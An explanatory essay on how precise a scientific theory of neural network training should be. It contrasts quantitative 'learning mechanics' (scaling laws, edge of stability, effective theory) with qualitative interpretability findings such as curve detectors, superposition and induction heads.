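# How precise a scientific theory of neural network training should be

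## What a theory of training predicts and how exact a prediction can be

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The largest networks have hundreds of billions of them. Training sets the weights. A computer starts from random values, measures the network's error on a set of examples, changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure works very well, but nobody has a general theory of it, and engineers found most of their methods by trial and error.

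Researchers who want a theory of training disagree about how precise it has to be. Some want equations that give the right numbers. Others would accept a proved bound, a forecast extrapolated from earlier runs, or a well-supported qualitative observation.

### The four ingredients of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe any deep learning system by its architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function f(x; θ), where x is an input and θ stands for all the weights. The data are the examples. The task is expressed as a *loss*, L(θ), a number that measures how badly the network with weights θ performs on those examples. For a language model, the loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next,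 averaged over the text. The learning rule is the procedure for changing the weights.

A recent set of experiments for OpenEuroLLM, a European language-model project, gives an idea of what the ingredients look like in practice. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with between 47 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Their data were up to 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of filtered web text and their loss was cross-entropy. Their learning rule, AdamW, is an elaboration of gradient descent, which most theory takes as its starting point:

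θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

Here θₜ is the list of weights after t steps, and θₜ₊₁ is the list one step later. The gradient, ∇L(θₜ), has one entry per weight, equal to the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. The minus sign makes the weights move in the direction of lower loss. The engineer chooses η, the *learning rate* or step size. The starting weights, θ₀, are usually random. In full-batch gradient descent, every example contributes to every step. In practice, engineers compute each step from a small random batch of examples, so the order of the data also adds randomness.

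Simon and colleagues point out that nothing in this equation is hidden, and an experimenter can record every weight at every step. But the weights interact in very complicated ways. A computer can find the outcome by iterating the equation, but that is just training the network. A theory has to predict some feature of the outcome without computing every step.

### What there is to predict

The path of the weights during training is the most detailed thing a theory could try to predict, but small disturbances early in training can change it greatly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained small image classifiers, copied each one at some point in training, disturbed the copy slightly, and then trained both versions on the same examples in the same order. When they made the disturbance at the very start, changing a single weight was enough to send the two networks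 to different solutions. The loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of final weights, forming a barrier that would not exist if both networks had settled in the same valley. The same disturbances made 0.5% of the way through training left much lower barriers. The networks that diverged still reached similar performance.

The psychologist Paul Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, borrowed a distinction from the chemist Irving Langmuir between systems in which small disturbances cancel out over the long run and systems in which they grow. A training run seems to do both, because small disturbances lead to very different weights but nearly the same performance.

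This is one reason theorists tend to prefer macroscopic statistics, which summarise many weights or many examples. The most important is *test loss*, the loss on examples kept out of training. It varies a little from run to run, which limits how exact a prediction can usefully be. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports training a 300-million-parameter language model five times on 200 million tokens, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The standard deviation of the loss was about 0.008. A theory that ignores this randomness cannot predict the loss of a single run of that model more accurately than that, though it might predict the average over many runs more closely.

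Loss curves can be compared more finely when runs share the same starting weights and data order. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports on runs of a 124-million-parameter model with different settings, chosen so that a proposed law predicts the same loss curve for all of them. With the same starting weights and data order, their curves differed by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average. Repeated runs with a different random start or data order differed by four to nine times as much. So a prediction accurate to 0.01 can be impressive or poor, depending on which sources of chance the experimenter has removed.

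*Sharpness* is the largest eigenvalue of the *Hessian*, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss, which describes how the slope changes as the weights move. It measures the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most steeply. Sharpness matters because gradient descent can become unstable when the curvature is too high for the learning rate. Suppose that in one direction the loss is a simple bowl, L = ½λw², with curvature λ. The gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η turns w into (1 − ηλ)w. The weight shrinks towards the bottom of the bowl if λ is below 2/η. Above that threshold, the multiplier is less than −1, so the weight jumps from side to side, further out each time. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200.

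Lastly, a theory might predict *representations*, the patterns of internal activity a network uses to encode its inputs. For a classifier, it might predict how the patterns for cats are positioned relative to those for dogs, and whether the patterns for each animal cluster more tightly during training.

### Grades of precision

Meehl complained that psychologists rarely tested their theories with predictions that could easily have failed. Forecasting how many inches of rain will fall on particular days is a demanding test of a theory of weather, whereas predicting that April will be wetter than May is barely a test, since a worthless theory would be right half the time. Meehl placed predictions of rank order and of the shape of a curve between these extremes, and most of his scheme applies to neural networks.

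An invented example shows the differences. Suppose test loss depends on the amount of training data, D, according to

L(D) = E + A·D^(−β)

where E is the part of the loss that no amount of data removes, A sets the scale, and the exponent β sets how fast the rest shrinks. Let E be 2, and let the reducible part, A·D^(−β), be 1 at the starting data size, so that the loss starts at 3. Suppose too that the theory under test puts β at 0.3.

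| Grade | Claim about the invented example | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A phenomenon exists | The amount of data affects the loss | No difference between small and large datasets |
| Direction | More data lowers the loss | The loss rises or stays level |
| Functional form | Every tenfold increase in data shrinks the reducible loss by the same factor | The factor changes from one tenfold step to the next |
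| Exponent | β is 0.3, so the factor is about one half | A steady factor of 0.79, which means β = 0.1 |
| Value with its error | Ten times the data gives a loss of 2.50 ± 0.02 | A loss of 2.55 |
| Whole trajectory | The loss at every step of the larger run, ending at 2.50 | The right final loss, reached along a different curve |

If β is 0.3, ten times the data brings the loss down to about 2.50. If β is 0.1, the same data brings it down to about 2.79. Reaching a loss of 2.5 would take about ten times the starting amount of data in the first case and 1,024 times in the second. The claim that more data helps is true in both cases, so it is enough for deciding whether to throw data away but of little use for deciding whether to pay for more.

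The uncertainty in an exponent carries over into every value calculated from it. If the theory gave β only as 0.30 ± 0.05, the loss at ten times the data could be anywhere from 2.45 to 2.56, and the ± 0.02 in the table would be too narrow.

A *directional prediction*, a claim that one quantity rises or falls with another, has to specify what else may change. Ajroldi and colleagues studied how the best learning rate changes as the training data grow. It fell when the batch size (the number of examples used in each step) was fixed, but rose when they tuned the batch size and the learning rate together. The prediction that more data calls for a smaller learning rate therefore held only at a fixed batch size.

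A prediction of functional form can be informative even if it gives no values. Meehl's example is Wien's law in early quantum theory. The law correctly predicted that measurements of radiation at different temperatures would fall on a single curve if physicists plotted them in the right way, but it did not give the formula for the curve.

The most ambitious predictions cover the whole trajectory of training, but they differ in how much detail they include. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), by Jeremy Cohen and colleagues, compared gradient descent with *gradient flow*, the smooth path that the weights would follow if the steps were infinitely small. For many of the networks they studied, though not all, the two paths stayed close until the sharpness reached 2/η and then diverged. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central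 Flows* (2024) gives an equation for the path after that point, averaged over time to smooth out the rapid oscillations. The averaged path can be an excellent prediction of where training goes without predicting whether the loss will spike at a given step. The model in *Edge Flow* (2026) also reproduces the oscillations in sharpness and the spikes in the loss.

### Where a number comes from

A *fitted prediction* comes from a curve whose constants researchers estimated from earlier training runs. A *derived prediction* comes from the architecture, data and learning rule, without being adjusted to fit the outcome it predicts. Either kind can be a *point prediction*, which states a value and its error, and either can be very accurate.

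The threshold 2/η is a derived number. It follows from the update equation, and it contains no constant that anyone tuned to match an experiment. Ajroldi and colleagues' forecasts of loss are fitted. They began with a common formula in which model size, N, and amount of data, D, each contribute a separate term:

L(N, D) = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

They estimated its five constants from smaller models and used it to predict the loss of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that they had left out of the fit. The root-mean-square error was 0.0174. A formula with one more constant, which lets model size and data interact, reduced the error to 0.0056. That is as precise as almost any derived prediction. But neither formula explains why the constants have the values they do, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents for realistic networks.

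Philosophers of science have long argued over a related distinction, between *prediction* and *accommodation*. In the older usage described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), a theory predicts a result if nobody had verified it when the theory was constructed, and accommodates it otherwise. A curve fitted to the losses of small models accommodates those losses but makes a real prediction about the larger model. That prediction can fail because of overfitting, the central concept in Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. A formula with enough adjustable constants will match accidental features of the data it was fitted to and then fail on new data. An extra constant nearly always improves the fit to old results, so a better prediction for the model left out of the fit is much stronger evidence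 for the longer formula.

With a derived number, the engineer can work out the effect of a change without running anything, an advantage that accuracy on one test does not measure. If the engineer halves the learning rate, for example, the threshold doubles. Fitted constants are specific to the conditions that produced them. Ajroldi and colleagues note that published exponents for the best learning rate and batch size vary substantially with dataset, architecture and training set-up, and that it is still unclear whether laws fitted to small models hold at much larger scales.

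### Findings and explanations

A finding that something happens can be more or less precise than the explanation of why it happens. In full-batch training, for example, the sharpness of a typical network climbs and then levels off near a specific value, 2/η. Researchers call this the *edge of stability*. The bowl calculation shows why 2/η is a boundary, but on its own it suggests that training should diverge there. The explanation for why it doesn't came later, and Simon and colleagues credit much of it to work from 2022. As the weights bounce across the steep direction, the bouncing pushes them towards flatter ground, which brings the sharpness back down. The initial climb is less well explained. Theorists have proved that it occurs in simplified networks, but they have no quantitative account of it for realistic ones.

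A *verbal explanation* names a cause but gives no equation for its effect. Ajroldi and colleagues offer one for the reversal in their learning-rate results. Larger datasets favour larger batches, and larger batches tend to go with larger learning rates, so the best learning rate may rise with dataset size when both settings are free. Their fitted constants allow a rough check. If some small interaction terms are left out, the best learning rate at batch size b and dataset size D varies as b^0.80·D^(−0.24), and the best batch size varies as D^0.46. Together these imply that the best learning rate grows as D^0.13. Fitting the jointly tuned results directly gave an exponent of 0.09, which has the same sign and is fairly close in size. All these constants come from the same set of runs, so the agreement is only a check on consistency. The explanation could still have failed this check, which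 would not have been possible without the fitted equations.

Researchers still have to decide how much precision to require of a theory of training, and for which quantities. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics*, an online introduction to the mathematical theory that Simon and colleagues hope to build, warns newcomers that no simple theory will cover every choice that goes into training, and advises them to ask about something specific. The same advice applies to the dispute over precision. It may be reasonable to demand exact numbers for test loss, which hardly changes from one random start to the next, but hopeless to demand them for the final value of a particular weight.

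## The case for requiring quantitative laws

Simon and colleagues think that a theory of training should consist of mathematical laws that experimenters can check. They call the theory they hope for *learning mechanics*, and they write, "No mechanics is a qualitative science; neither will be learning mechanics." In physics, mechanics is the study of how forces move objects. They think of training similarly, with the gradient pushing the weights through the space of possible settings.

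Most of this theory does not exist yet. *A Quickstart Guide to Learning Mechanics*, which summarises the field as of 2025, describes the successes so far as "notable but few". The paper is therefore partly a forecast and partly an argument about the standard that theorists should hold themselves to. On the day the paper came out, Imbue, the AI company that funds Simon's research, published an interview in which he and Kunin explain some of the reasoning more plainly than the paper does (Imbue, 2026).

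### Seven aims

Simon and colleagues list seven properties that the theory should have. It should be *fundamental*: theorists should start from the equations of training and eventually explain any assumptions they make along the way. It should be *comprehensive*, describing the training process, the representations and the final weights in a single picture, and *intuitive*, with simple insight valued above technical complexity. It should be *useful* to engineers, for example by sparing them much of the trial and error in choosing settings such as the learning rate. It should also be *mathematical*, *predictive* and *humble*, and these three properties determine how precise it has to be.

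They want the theory to be mathematical, meaning that it should make unambiguous quantitative statements about important properties of networks. The claim that large models learn similar representations, even when engineers train them differently, shows why ambiguity is a problem. There are many ways to compare the representations of two networks, and no experiment can settle the claim until someone chooses one. Simon told Imbue that he expects some versions of the claim to be true and others false, so the main task is to decide what similarity means. Kunin added that dissimilar things can look alike in high dimensions.

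The predictive aim is for simple, repeatable measurements to support the theory's claims, and for theorists to verify every major development unambiguously by experiment. A prediction about sharpness meets this standard because anyone can train a small network and check it. Results are harder to repeat when they depend on a person's judgement of what an internal pattern means.

Humility means being explicit about where the theory fails. Every branch of physics has a range of conditions in which it works, and physicists teach the limits along with the laws. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to break down in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, and they accept this in exchange for a simple picture of the cases they care about. But if theorists draw the boundary only after a prediction fails, they can dismiss any failure as a special case. Humility adds to the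 theory's precision only if they state the boundary beforehand, preferably as a number.

### Why vagueness has less excuse here

The argument for this standard starts from the fact that deep learning researchers already know the governing equations, because engineers wrote them. In many other sciences, researchers have to infer the equations from observations. Simon and Kunin have both worked alongside neuroscientists at Berkeley, and Simon told Imbue that a theorist of the brain can write down any model but can measure very little of what it describes. A theorist of neural networks can measure everything. Experiments are also relatively inexpensive and quick, so researchers can soon find out if a predicted number is wrong.

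None of this guarantees that simple laws exist. As evidence that they do, Simon and colleagues point to regularities that experimenters have already found in macroscopic statistics, such as the power laws for test loss and the levelling-off of sharpness at 2/η. They also expect more regularity in larger networks. Simon compares this to a box of gas. Tracking 100 molecules would be a very messy problem, but a box with 10²⁰ of them obeys a simple law relating pressure, volume and temperature. He illustrates the idea with the expression 5 + 1/x, which equals 5.1 at x = 10 and 5.0001 at x = 10,000, so the error from ignoring the second term shrinks as x grows. Large language models now have layers about 10,000 neurons wide, which is why Imbue describes approximations that assume infinite width as meaningful in a way they weren't before.

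Exact numbers also help theorists find explanations. A plateau in sharpness could have many causes, but a plateau near 2/η led theorists to the instability of gradient descent. Simon says that when a team studying scaling at a large AI company finds an exponent that appears to be two, within error bars, a theorist can often find a reason why it should be two. Knowing only that one quantity increases with another rules out far fewer explanations.

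Engineers need numbers for a different reason. Kunin points out that someone who trains a network chooses only the starting conditions and leaves the rest to the training process, whereas someone who designs a bridge decides its shape directly. A theory has to connect those starting choices to the finished model, and when each choice costs money, the size of an effect matters as much as its direction.

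This is a good argument for testing claims numerically, but it has two weak points. First, theorists lack one of the four ingredients of training, the data, in a form they can calculate with. Anyone can inspect the training examples, but nobody has an equation for the distribution of natural text or images, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that such distributions "have defied simple characterization". Second, Simon also acknowledges that large models are too expensive to train repeatedly with different settings, so exact predictions are easiest to test on networks much smaller than the ones people most want to understand.

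Known equations do not always lead to simple laws. Physicists know the equations of fluid flow, but as Simon and colleagues note, it is extremely difficult to solve for the path of a turbulent fluid. But physicists can calculate one number, the Reynolds number, that predicts whether the flow will be turbulent. Simon and colleagues also caution that most macroscopic statistics of neural networks obey no simple and general law, or don't seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. So it would be unreasonable to demand a law for every statistic, and theorists have to search for the ones that obey laws.

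### What the standard does not require

The laws do not have to come with proofs. Classical learning theory produces worst-case guarantees, which hold for every case that satisfies the theorem's assumptions. Simon and colleagues would rather have accurate predictions of what happens on average. Suppose that networks of some kind nearly always misclassify about 5% of new images. A theorem that the error is below 60% would not help anyone choose between two networks. An unproved calculation that gave 5.2% would be much closer to what the researchers want. Simon thinks that an end-to-end theory of the kind classical guarantees provided for simpler models is still some way off for deep learning. In the meantime he is content with separate pockets of understanding, which he hopes theorists will join together over the next decade or so.

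Simon and colleagues want the theory to have a level of detail that gives insight, so it does not have to describe every weight. They compare a complete description to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use.

Simon and colleagues want the theory to explain fitted scaling laws, so a good fit alone is not enough for them. They call predicting scaling exponents from first principles "a decisive test" of any theory of why the laws hold.

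### How close a prediction has to be

Despite this emphasis on numbers, Simon and colleagues do not say how large an error would count as a failure. They want calculations that "closely predict" experimental results, and they say that theories of the edge of stability "closely match" experiment and that one rule's predictions about first-layer weights are often "strikingly accurate".

The omission affects even their decisive test. Suppose the measured exponent for data is 0.30 and a theory gives 0.27. To halve the reducible part of the loss, an engineer needs about 10 times as much data, and the theory predicts 13 times. Many people would call that close. But to cut the reducible loss to a tenth, the engineer needs about 2,150 times as much data, and the theory predicts about 5,050. An error in the exponent that is tolerable for the smaller improvement would therefore be very expensive for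 the larger one.

No single tolerance would suit every quantity, since some vary far more than others between repeated runs. But Simon and colleagues could have proposed a rule, such as comparing a prediction's error with the spread between runs that differ only in their random start. Without such a rule, two theorists can disagree about whether the same two curves match, which makes "unambiguous" verification difficult.

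### Where the approach comes from

Physicists have studied learning in this way since the 1980s, when John Hopfield, Daniel Amit, Elizabeth Gardner and others applied statistical physics to simple neural networks. Statistical physics explains how many particles together produce a few stable quantities, such as pressure. Theories of learning based on it describe how a typical network behaves but give no guarantees about the worst one. Simon and colleagues say this community of physicists has largely shaped their perspective.

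Roberts and Yaida, in collaboration with Boris Hanin, developed the approach for deep networks in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). They call their method an *effective theory*, a physicist's term for a simple description of a complicated system that leaves out most of its microscopic detail. They start, as Simon and colleagues later did, from the observation that researchers already know the microscopic rules by which a network computes, so the task is to explain its large-scale regularities. They also hold that theorists must put accurate predictions ahead of easy mathematics when they have to choose.

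Their aim is to calculate the function that a network computes after training. If the weights start at θ₀ and finish at θ*, and if θ is treated for simplicity as a single number, the trained function is

f(x; θ*) = f(x; θ₀) + (θ* − θ₀)·f′ + ½(θ* − θ₀)²·f″ + …

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives with respect to the weights, measured at the start. This is hard to use as it stands. The series has infinitely many terms, each term is random because the starting weights are random, and θ* depends on the whole course of training.

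All these difficulties disappear if the network is infinitely wide. Only the first two terms of the series matter, the equations of training become linear, and theorists can solve them exactly. Across random starts, the trained functions then follow a Gaussian distribution. But this solution is wrong about real networks in important ways. In this limit, the result does not depend on the details of the learning algorithm, whereas in practice it does. The internal representations also stay as they were at the random start, so the network learns no features.

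Roberts and Yaida therefore treat a real network as an infinitely wide one plus corrections. If n is the width and p(f*) is the distribution of trained functions, they write

p(f*) = p₀(f*) + p₁(f*)/n + p₂(f*)/n² + …

The first term, p₀, is the infinite-width answer. The calculation stops at the next term, p₁/n, which requires derivatives up to third order. This correction is enough to restore both feature learning and the dependence on the learning algorithm.

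They also work out when the calculation should fail. The size of each correction relative to the one before depends on L/n, the ratio of depth (the number of layers, L) to width (the number of neurons per layer, n). When L/n is small but not zero, the first correction gives an accurate description. When it is much greater than one, networks behave chaotically, vary greatly from one random start to the next, and have no simple effective description. Simon gives a depth of 100 and a width of 10,000 as typical of a large language model today, so the ratio is 0.01. If the constants involved are of ordinary size, the first correction is then about 1% and the neglected one about 0.01%. For a network 50 layers deep and only 100 neurons wide, the ratio is 0.5, and the neglected correction is half as large as the first. These figures are only a rough guide for language models, because most of the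 book is about a simpler architecture, the multilayer perceptron.

The ratio L/n meets the humble aim because anyone can calculate it before training and use it to judge when not to trust the theory. The book does less well on the predictive aim. Roberts and Yaida report that they checked all their formulas by experiment, but they deliberately left out the plots, arguing that readers learn little from seeing two curves overlap and can easily run the checks themselves. The book therefore doesn't show how large the remaining discrepancies were.

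Theorists now favour a different infinite-width limit. It scales the network's output by 1/n instead of the older limit's 1/√n, so the weights have to move further to compensate, and the representations change even at infinite width. Simon and colleagues consider this the better limit to study because it keeps feature learning without needing a correction, though Simon says it is far harder to analyse.

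### What a theory of aggregates leaves out

The main objection in *Quick Paper Review*, a response to the paper on the online forum LessWrong, is that a theory could meet this standard of precision and still miss much of what people want to know. The reviewer argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, and so could not serve as a rigorous tool for auditing one. On this view, it would be a theory of some important aspects of deep learning, but not of everything the paper's title promises. For example, a theory could predict a language model's test loss to three decimal places without telling an auditor whether the model adds numbers by carrying digits or by some shortcut that fails on long sums.

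A commenter on the review points out that nearly every substance behaves like a gas under the right conditions, whatever its molecules are like, but the stress at which a piece of metal fractures can depend on the details of that particular piece. Similarly, some properties of neural networks may hold regardless of a network's details, while others may depend on them. The commenter thinks most of the theory's successes so far are coarse results that have more to do with how signals pass through a network than with what it computes.

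The reviewer's "no hope" is too strong for simple tasks. Kunin told Imbue that he and Simon helped develop a framework for networks whose weights start very close to zero. These networks learn one feature at a time. They used the framework to prove why networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like the hours on a clock) represent numbers with waves of particular frequencies. Those waves are part of the algorithm the network learns. But Kunin picks such tasks because the right features are known in advance. He hopes that networks learn the same way when nobody knows the features, but this is still unproven for language models.

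The reviewer also doubts that the theory is useful, arguing that theorists have mostly explained phenomena that experimenters had already found. The notable exception is a set of rules for adjusting the learning rate and other settings as models grow, but the reviewer says even those could have come from experiments or simple toy models. The reviewer adds that engineers who work on language models say academic theory has not helped them, but Simon says developers relied heavily on one technique for adjusting settings with model size around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both reports are second-hand, so they are weak evidence.

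Simon and colleagues largely agree with the reviewer about scope. They write that deep learning needs study at several levels, and they compare learning mechanics to physics, *mechanistic interpretability* to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers take trained networks apart to identify the features and circuits that produce their behaviour. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. They also think it natural that interpretability remains largely qualitative, because meaningful categories are hard to put into equations. For example, nobody can write down a formula that tells dogs from cats by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

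In the interview, Simon says that some things are much easier with a quantitative science than with a qualitative one, and that the reverse is also true. It would be very difficult to explain thought from quantum physics alone, but impossible to explain why neurons fire without atomic physics. The slogan about mechanics therefore sets a standard only for work that claims to be mechanics, and leaves researchers at other levels free to work differently.

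Even learning mechanics currently relies a good deal on qualitative ideas. Simon explains the rise in sharpness during training by saying that the weight matrices of different layers tend to grow and to align with each other. He calls this a personal hunch and a qualitative explanation that he and his collaborators still have to turn into a quantitative theory. The use of infinite limits also depends on a qualitative idea, which Simon and colleagues call the *Discretization Hypothesis*: a real network is a rough approximation to an ideal network of infinite size, and being finite typically makes its performance worse while saving data, time and computation. The hypothesis predicts the direction of these effects. Simon has shown that it holds for a class of simple models that do not learn features, but nobody has yet made it precise for neural networks in general. He and his colleagues nevertheless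 say that little in the mathematical study of large models makes sense without it.

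## The case for qualitative findings

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often report that some structure exists inside a network without giving a numerical law for it. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of the AI company Anthropic defend this practice in *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024). They think that qualitative and quantitative work often help each other, but they want researchers to treat qualitative results as "first class citizens" and to keep returning to them as a check on their numbers.

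### Why numbers can come too early

Most scientists train in mature fields, where earlier generations have settled what to measure. Olah and Jermyn worry that habits from those fields will mislead people in interpretability, which has no such agreement. Researchers still dispute whether it makes sense to describe a network in terms of *features*, meaning properties of the input that the network detects, such as a curve or a floppy ear. Sciences often go through a stage like this; doctors, for example, could not count white blood cells until someone had discovered cells.

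A mature field also has only a few hypotheses to choose between. Physicists can design a gravitational-wave experiment to compare general relativity with a specific rival by measuring a single number that the two theories predict differently. When nobody knows which hypotheses to consider, a single number carries too little information to suggest a hypothesis.

Summary statistics can also hide most of what is in the data. Olah and Jermyn's example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that have almost the same means, standard deviations and correlation but look very different when graphed. In the first, the points are scattered loosely around a straight line, and in the second, they form a smooth curve. In the third, all but one of the points lie on a straight line, and in the fourth, all but one have the same horizontal position.

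The risk is greater when researchers invent the statistic themselves. Olah and Jermyn describe papers that define a metric, claim it corresponds to an interesting property, and then measure it rigorously, with error bars. The rigour is wasted if the metric doesn't track the property. They admit that this happened in their own team's work on *dictionary learning*, a way of breaking a network's activity down into a large set of candidate features. The summary statistics for one modification of the method looked very promising, and the team realised they were misleading only later, after inspecting the features themselves.

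This criticism largely doesn't apply to sharpness, which has an exact definition, and the bowl calculation shows why it matters for stability. Nobody has a comparable argument for any measure of how meaningful a feature is.

This argument supports qualitative work while the field is young, but it does not show that interpretability will stay qualitative once it matures. Simon and colleagues give a reason it might when they concede that "semantically-meaningful functions resist mathematical characterization". A trained network is itself a formula for such a function, but it has millions of terms, far too many for a person to learn much from it.

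### How to recognise real structure

Without statistical significance, researchers need another way to tell a real pattern from an imagined one. Olah and Jermyn propose the *signal of structure*, which is structure in an observation that must come from the object being studied, rather than from the measurement or any other source, even if nobody understands it. It applies to patterns that nobody predicted, whereas a significance test compares one hypothesis, preferably chosen in advance, with chance. The signal of structure rules out chance because the patterns are so complex.

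One example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which some neurons detect curves. The weights connecting one curve detector to another form a grid, and the positive weights in the grid trace out a curve. A calculation with invented numbers shows why this is convincing. Suppose the grid has 25 weights, each equally likely to be positive or negative, which gives 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible arrangements of signs. If a researcher would accept 1,000 of them as curves and looked through 100 grids, the chance of finding even one by accident would be about 1 in 340. Neighbouring weights often resemble each other, so the true chance would be higher. But the pattern also rotates from one detector to the next to match the angle each detects, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

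Olah and Jermyn say that the most striking structures remain notable even if they were cherry-picked. A biologist who found cells in one sample after looking at hundreds of dull ones would still have found cells. But cherry-picking does matter for claims about how common something is, because one beautiful circuit shows that such circuits exist, not that they make up most of the network.

The other sources of structure are sometimes hard to exclude. A *saliency map* highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network's answer. Some methods produce maps that look highly structured, but much of that structure comes from the original image, so it may reveal little about the network. Olah and Jermyn conclude that these maps need support from some other argument or experiment, not that they are worthless. A researcher could, for example, replace the network's weights with random ones and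 make the map again. If the map hardly changed, it would not be showing anything the network had learned.

They also look for a principled understanding of what the researcher is seeing. A magnifying glass is easy to trust because it only makes things bigger. Weights are worth examining because the network computes with them.

Olah and Jermyn think that scaling laws, like pictures, can carry the signal of structure, because test loss falls along such a clean line on logarithmic axes. In both cases, the signal shows that structure exists, but researchers need further evidence to say what it is.

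### Networks as objects of natural science

*Zoom In* (2020), an earlier essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, discusses that further evidence. At the time, some researchers wanted to judge interpretability methods by their scores on a benchmark, and others by studies of whether the methods helped users. Olah and colleagues thought these standards focused more on whether a method is useful than on whether its findings are true. They suggested that researchers study a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making empirical claims that could turn out to be false.

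Reliable claims of this kind are very hard to make about a whole network, so Olah and colleagues concentrated on *circuits*, small sets of features and the weights that connect them. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effects of editing its weights. But a claim about a circuit covers much less than a claim about what the whole model does.

Their most careful example was the family of curve detectors in InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and each responds to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence:

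- When a computer adjusts an image to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible, the result is a curve.
- The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves at the expected angle.
- Artificial curves excite it only near that angle, and straight lines and sharp corners do not excite it strongly.
- If an experimenter rotates a photograph, the neuron gradually stops responding and the next one in the family takes over.
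- The weights leading into the neuron amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
- Later neurons use its output to detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
- When the researchers set all the weights by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, the result behaved much like the original.

The handmade circuit is probably the most demanding of these tests, since a wrong explanation would be unlikely to produce weights that work. Several of the other tests involve numbers, such as the strength of the response at each angle, but the finding is qualitative because no law predicted that curve detectors would appear or prefer a radius of 60 pixels.

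Olah and colleagues acknowledged that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else. They were less cautious in saying that the typical neuron, or combination of neurons, is understandable. They based this on thousands of hours of looking at neurons, which others can't easily check. They also suspected that different networks learn the same features and circuits, but called their evidence "anecdotal".

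### Superposition

In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer has one dimension for each neuron. Olah and colleagues noticed superposition in InceptionV1. One neuron in that network detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, though the researchers had expected to find a similar car neuron there.

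They also found neurons with several unrelated meanings, such as one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. These neurons make circuits much harder to read, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Their explanation was mostly verbal. Sharing neurons saves the network space for more important tasks, and the network can still tell the features apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The mathematical part was that a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

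As a small example of the trade-off, suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions, as arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart. It reads each feature by measuring how far the current activity extends along that feature's arrow and replacing negative results with zero, as many real networks do. If one feature is active with strength 1, the measurements are 1, −½ and −½, so the network correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active, each with strength 1, they interfere, and the network reads each of them as ½ instead of 1.

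How much this matters depends on how often the features occur. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 0.03% of inputs. The network then makes a mistake on only about 1 in 100 of the inputs that contain any feature. If each feature is active on half of all inputs, the network makes a mistake on more than half of such inputs.

The original observation therefore led to a numerical question about how rare features have to be for a network to store more of them than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues investigated this in 2022 by training toy networks on artificial data, so they knew all the features. The networks stored only as many features as they had dimensions when the features were common, but stored more when the features were rare enough.

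In the simplest case, features point in random directions, and the average squared overlap between two of them in a network of width n is 1/n, so wider networks have less interference. Ziming Liu and co-authors used this geometry in 2025 to explain why loss falls as language models grow. But real features do not point in random directions. Simon and colleagues note that correlations in the data shape their arrangement, and list this among the interpretability discoveries that have prompted new mathematical theory.

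### Induction heads

An *attention head* is a part of a transformer that lets the model use information from earlier tokens as it processes the current one. An *induction head* is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story mentions a character called Zorbin Vale, and "Zorbin" appears again later. The induction head uses information from the text that followed the earlier "Zorbin", which makes the model more likely to predict "Vale" next.

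This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head labels every token with the one before it, so "Vale" carries the label "Zorbin". The induction head then searches for a label that matches the current token and copies the token that carries it. Researchers first described the mechanism in two-layer transformers. They did not find it in one-layer transformers, which have no earlier head to do the labelling.

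Much of this was numerical from the start. An attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that add up to one. Researchers can test whether a head is an induction head by feeding the model a random sequence of tokens twice and measuring how much attention the head gives to the correct place. This is a good control because the sequence has no meaning. If the tokens come at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, no model can have an average loss below about 10.8 on the first pass. On the second pass, perfect copying would bring the loss close to zero.

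In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, and that models become much better at *in-context learning* in the same period. They measured in-context learning as the difference between the loss on the 500th token of a text and the loss on the 50th. When they changed the architecture so that a one-layer model could form induction heads, that model showed the sudden improvement too. But their causal evidence was strong only for small models. For large ones, they mainly showed that the two changes happen together.

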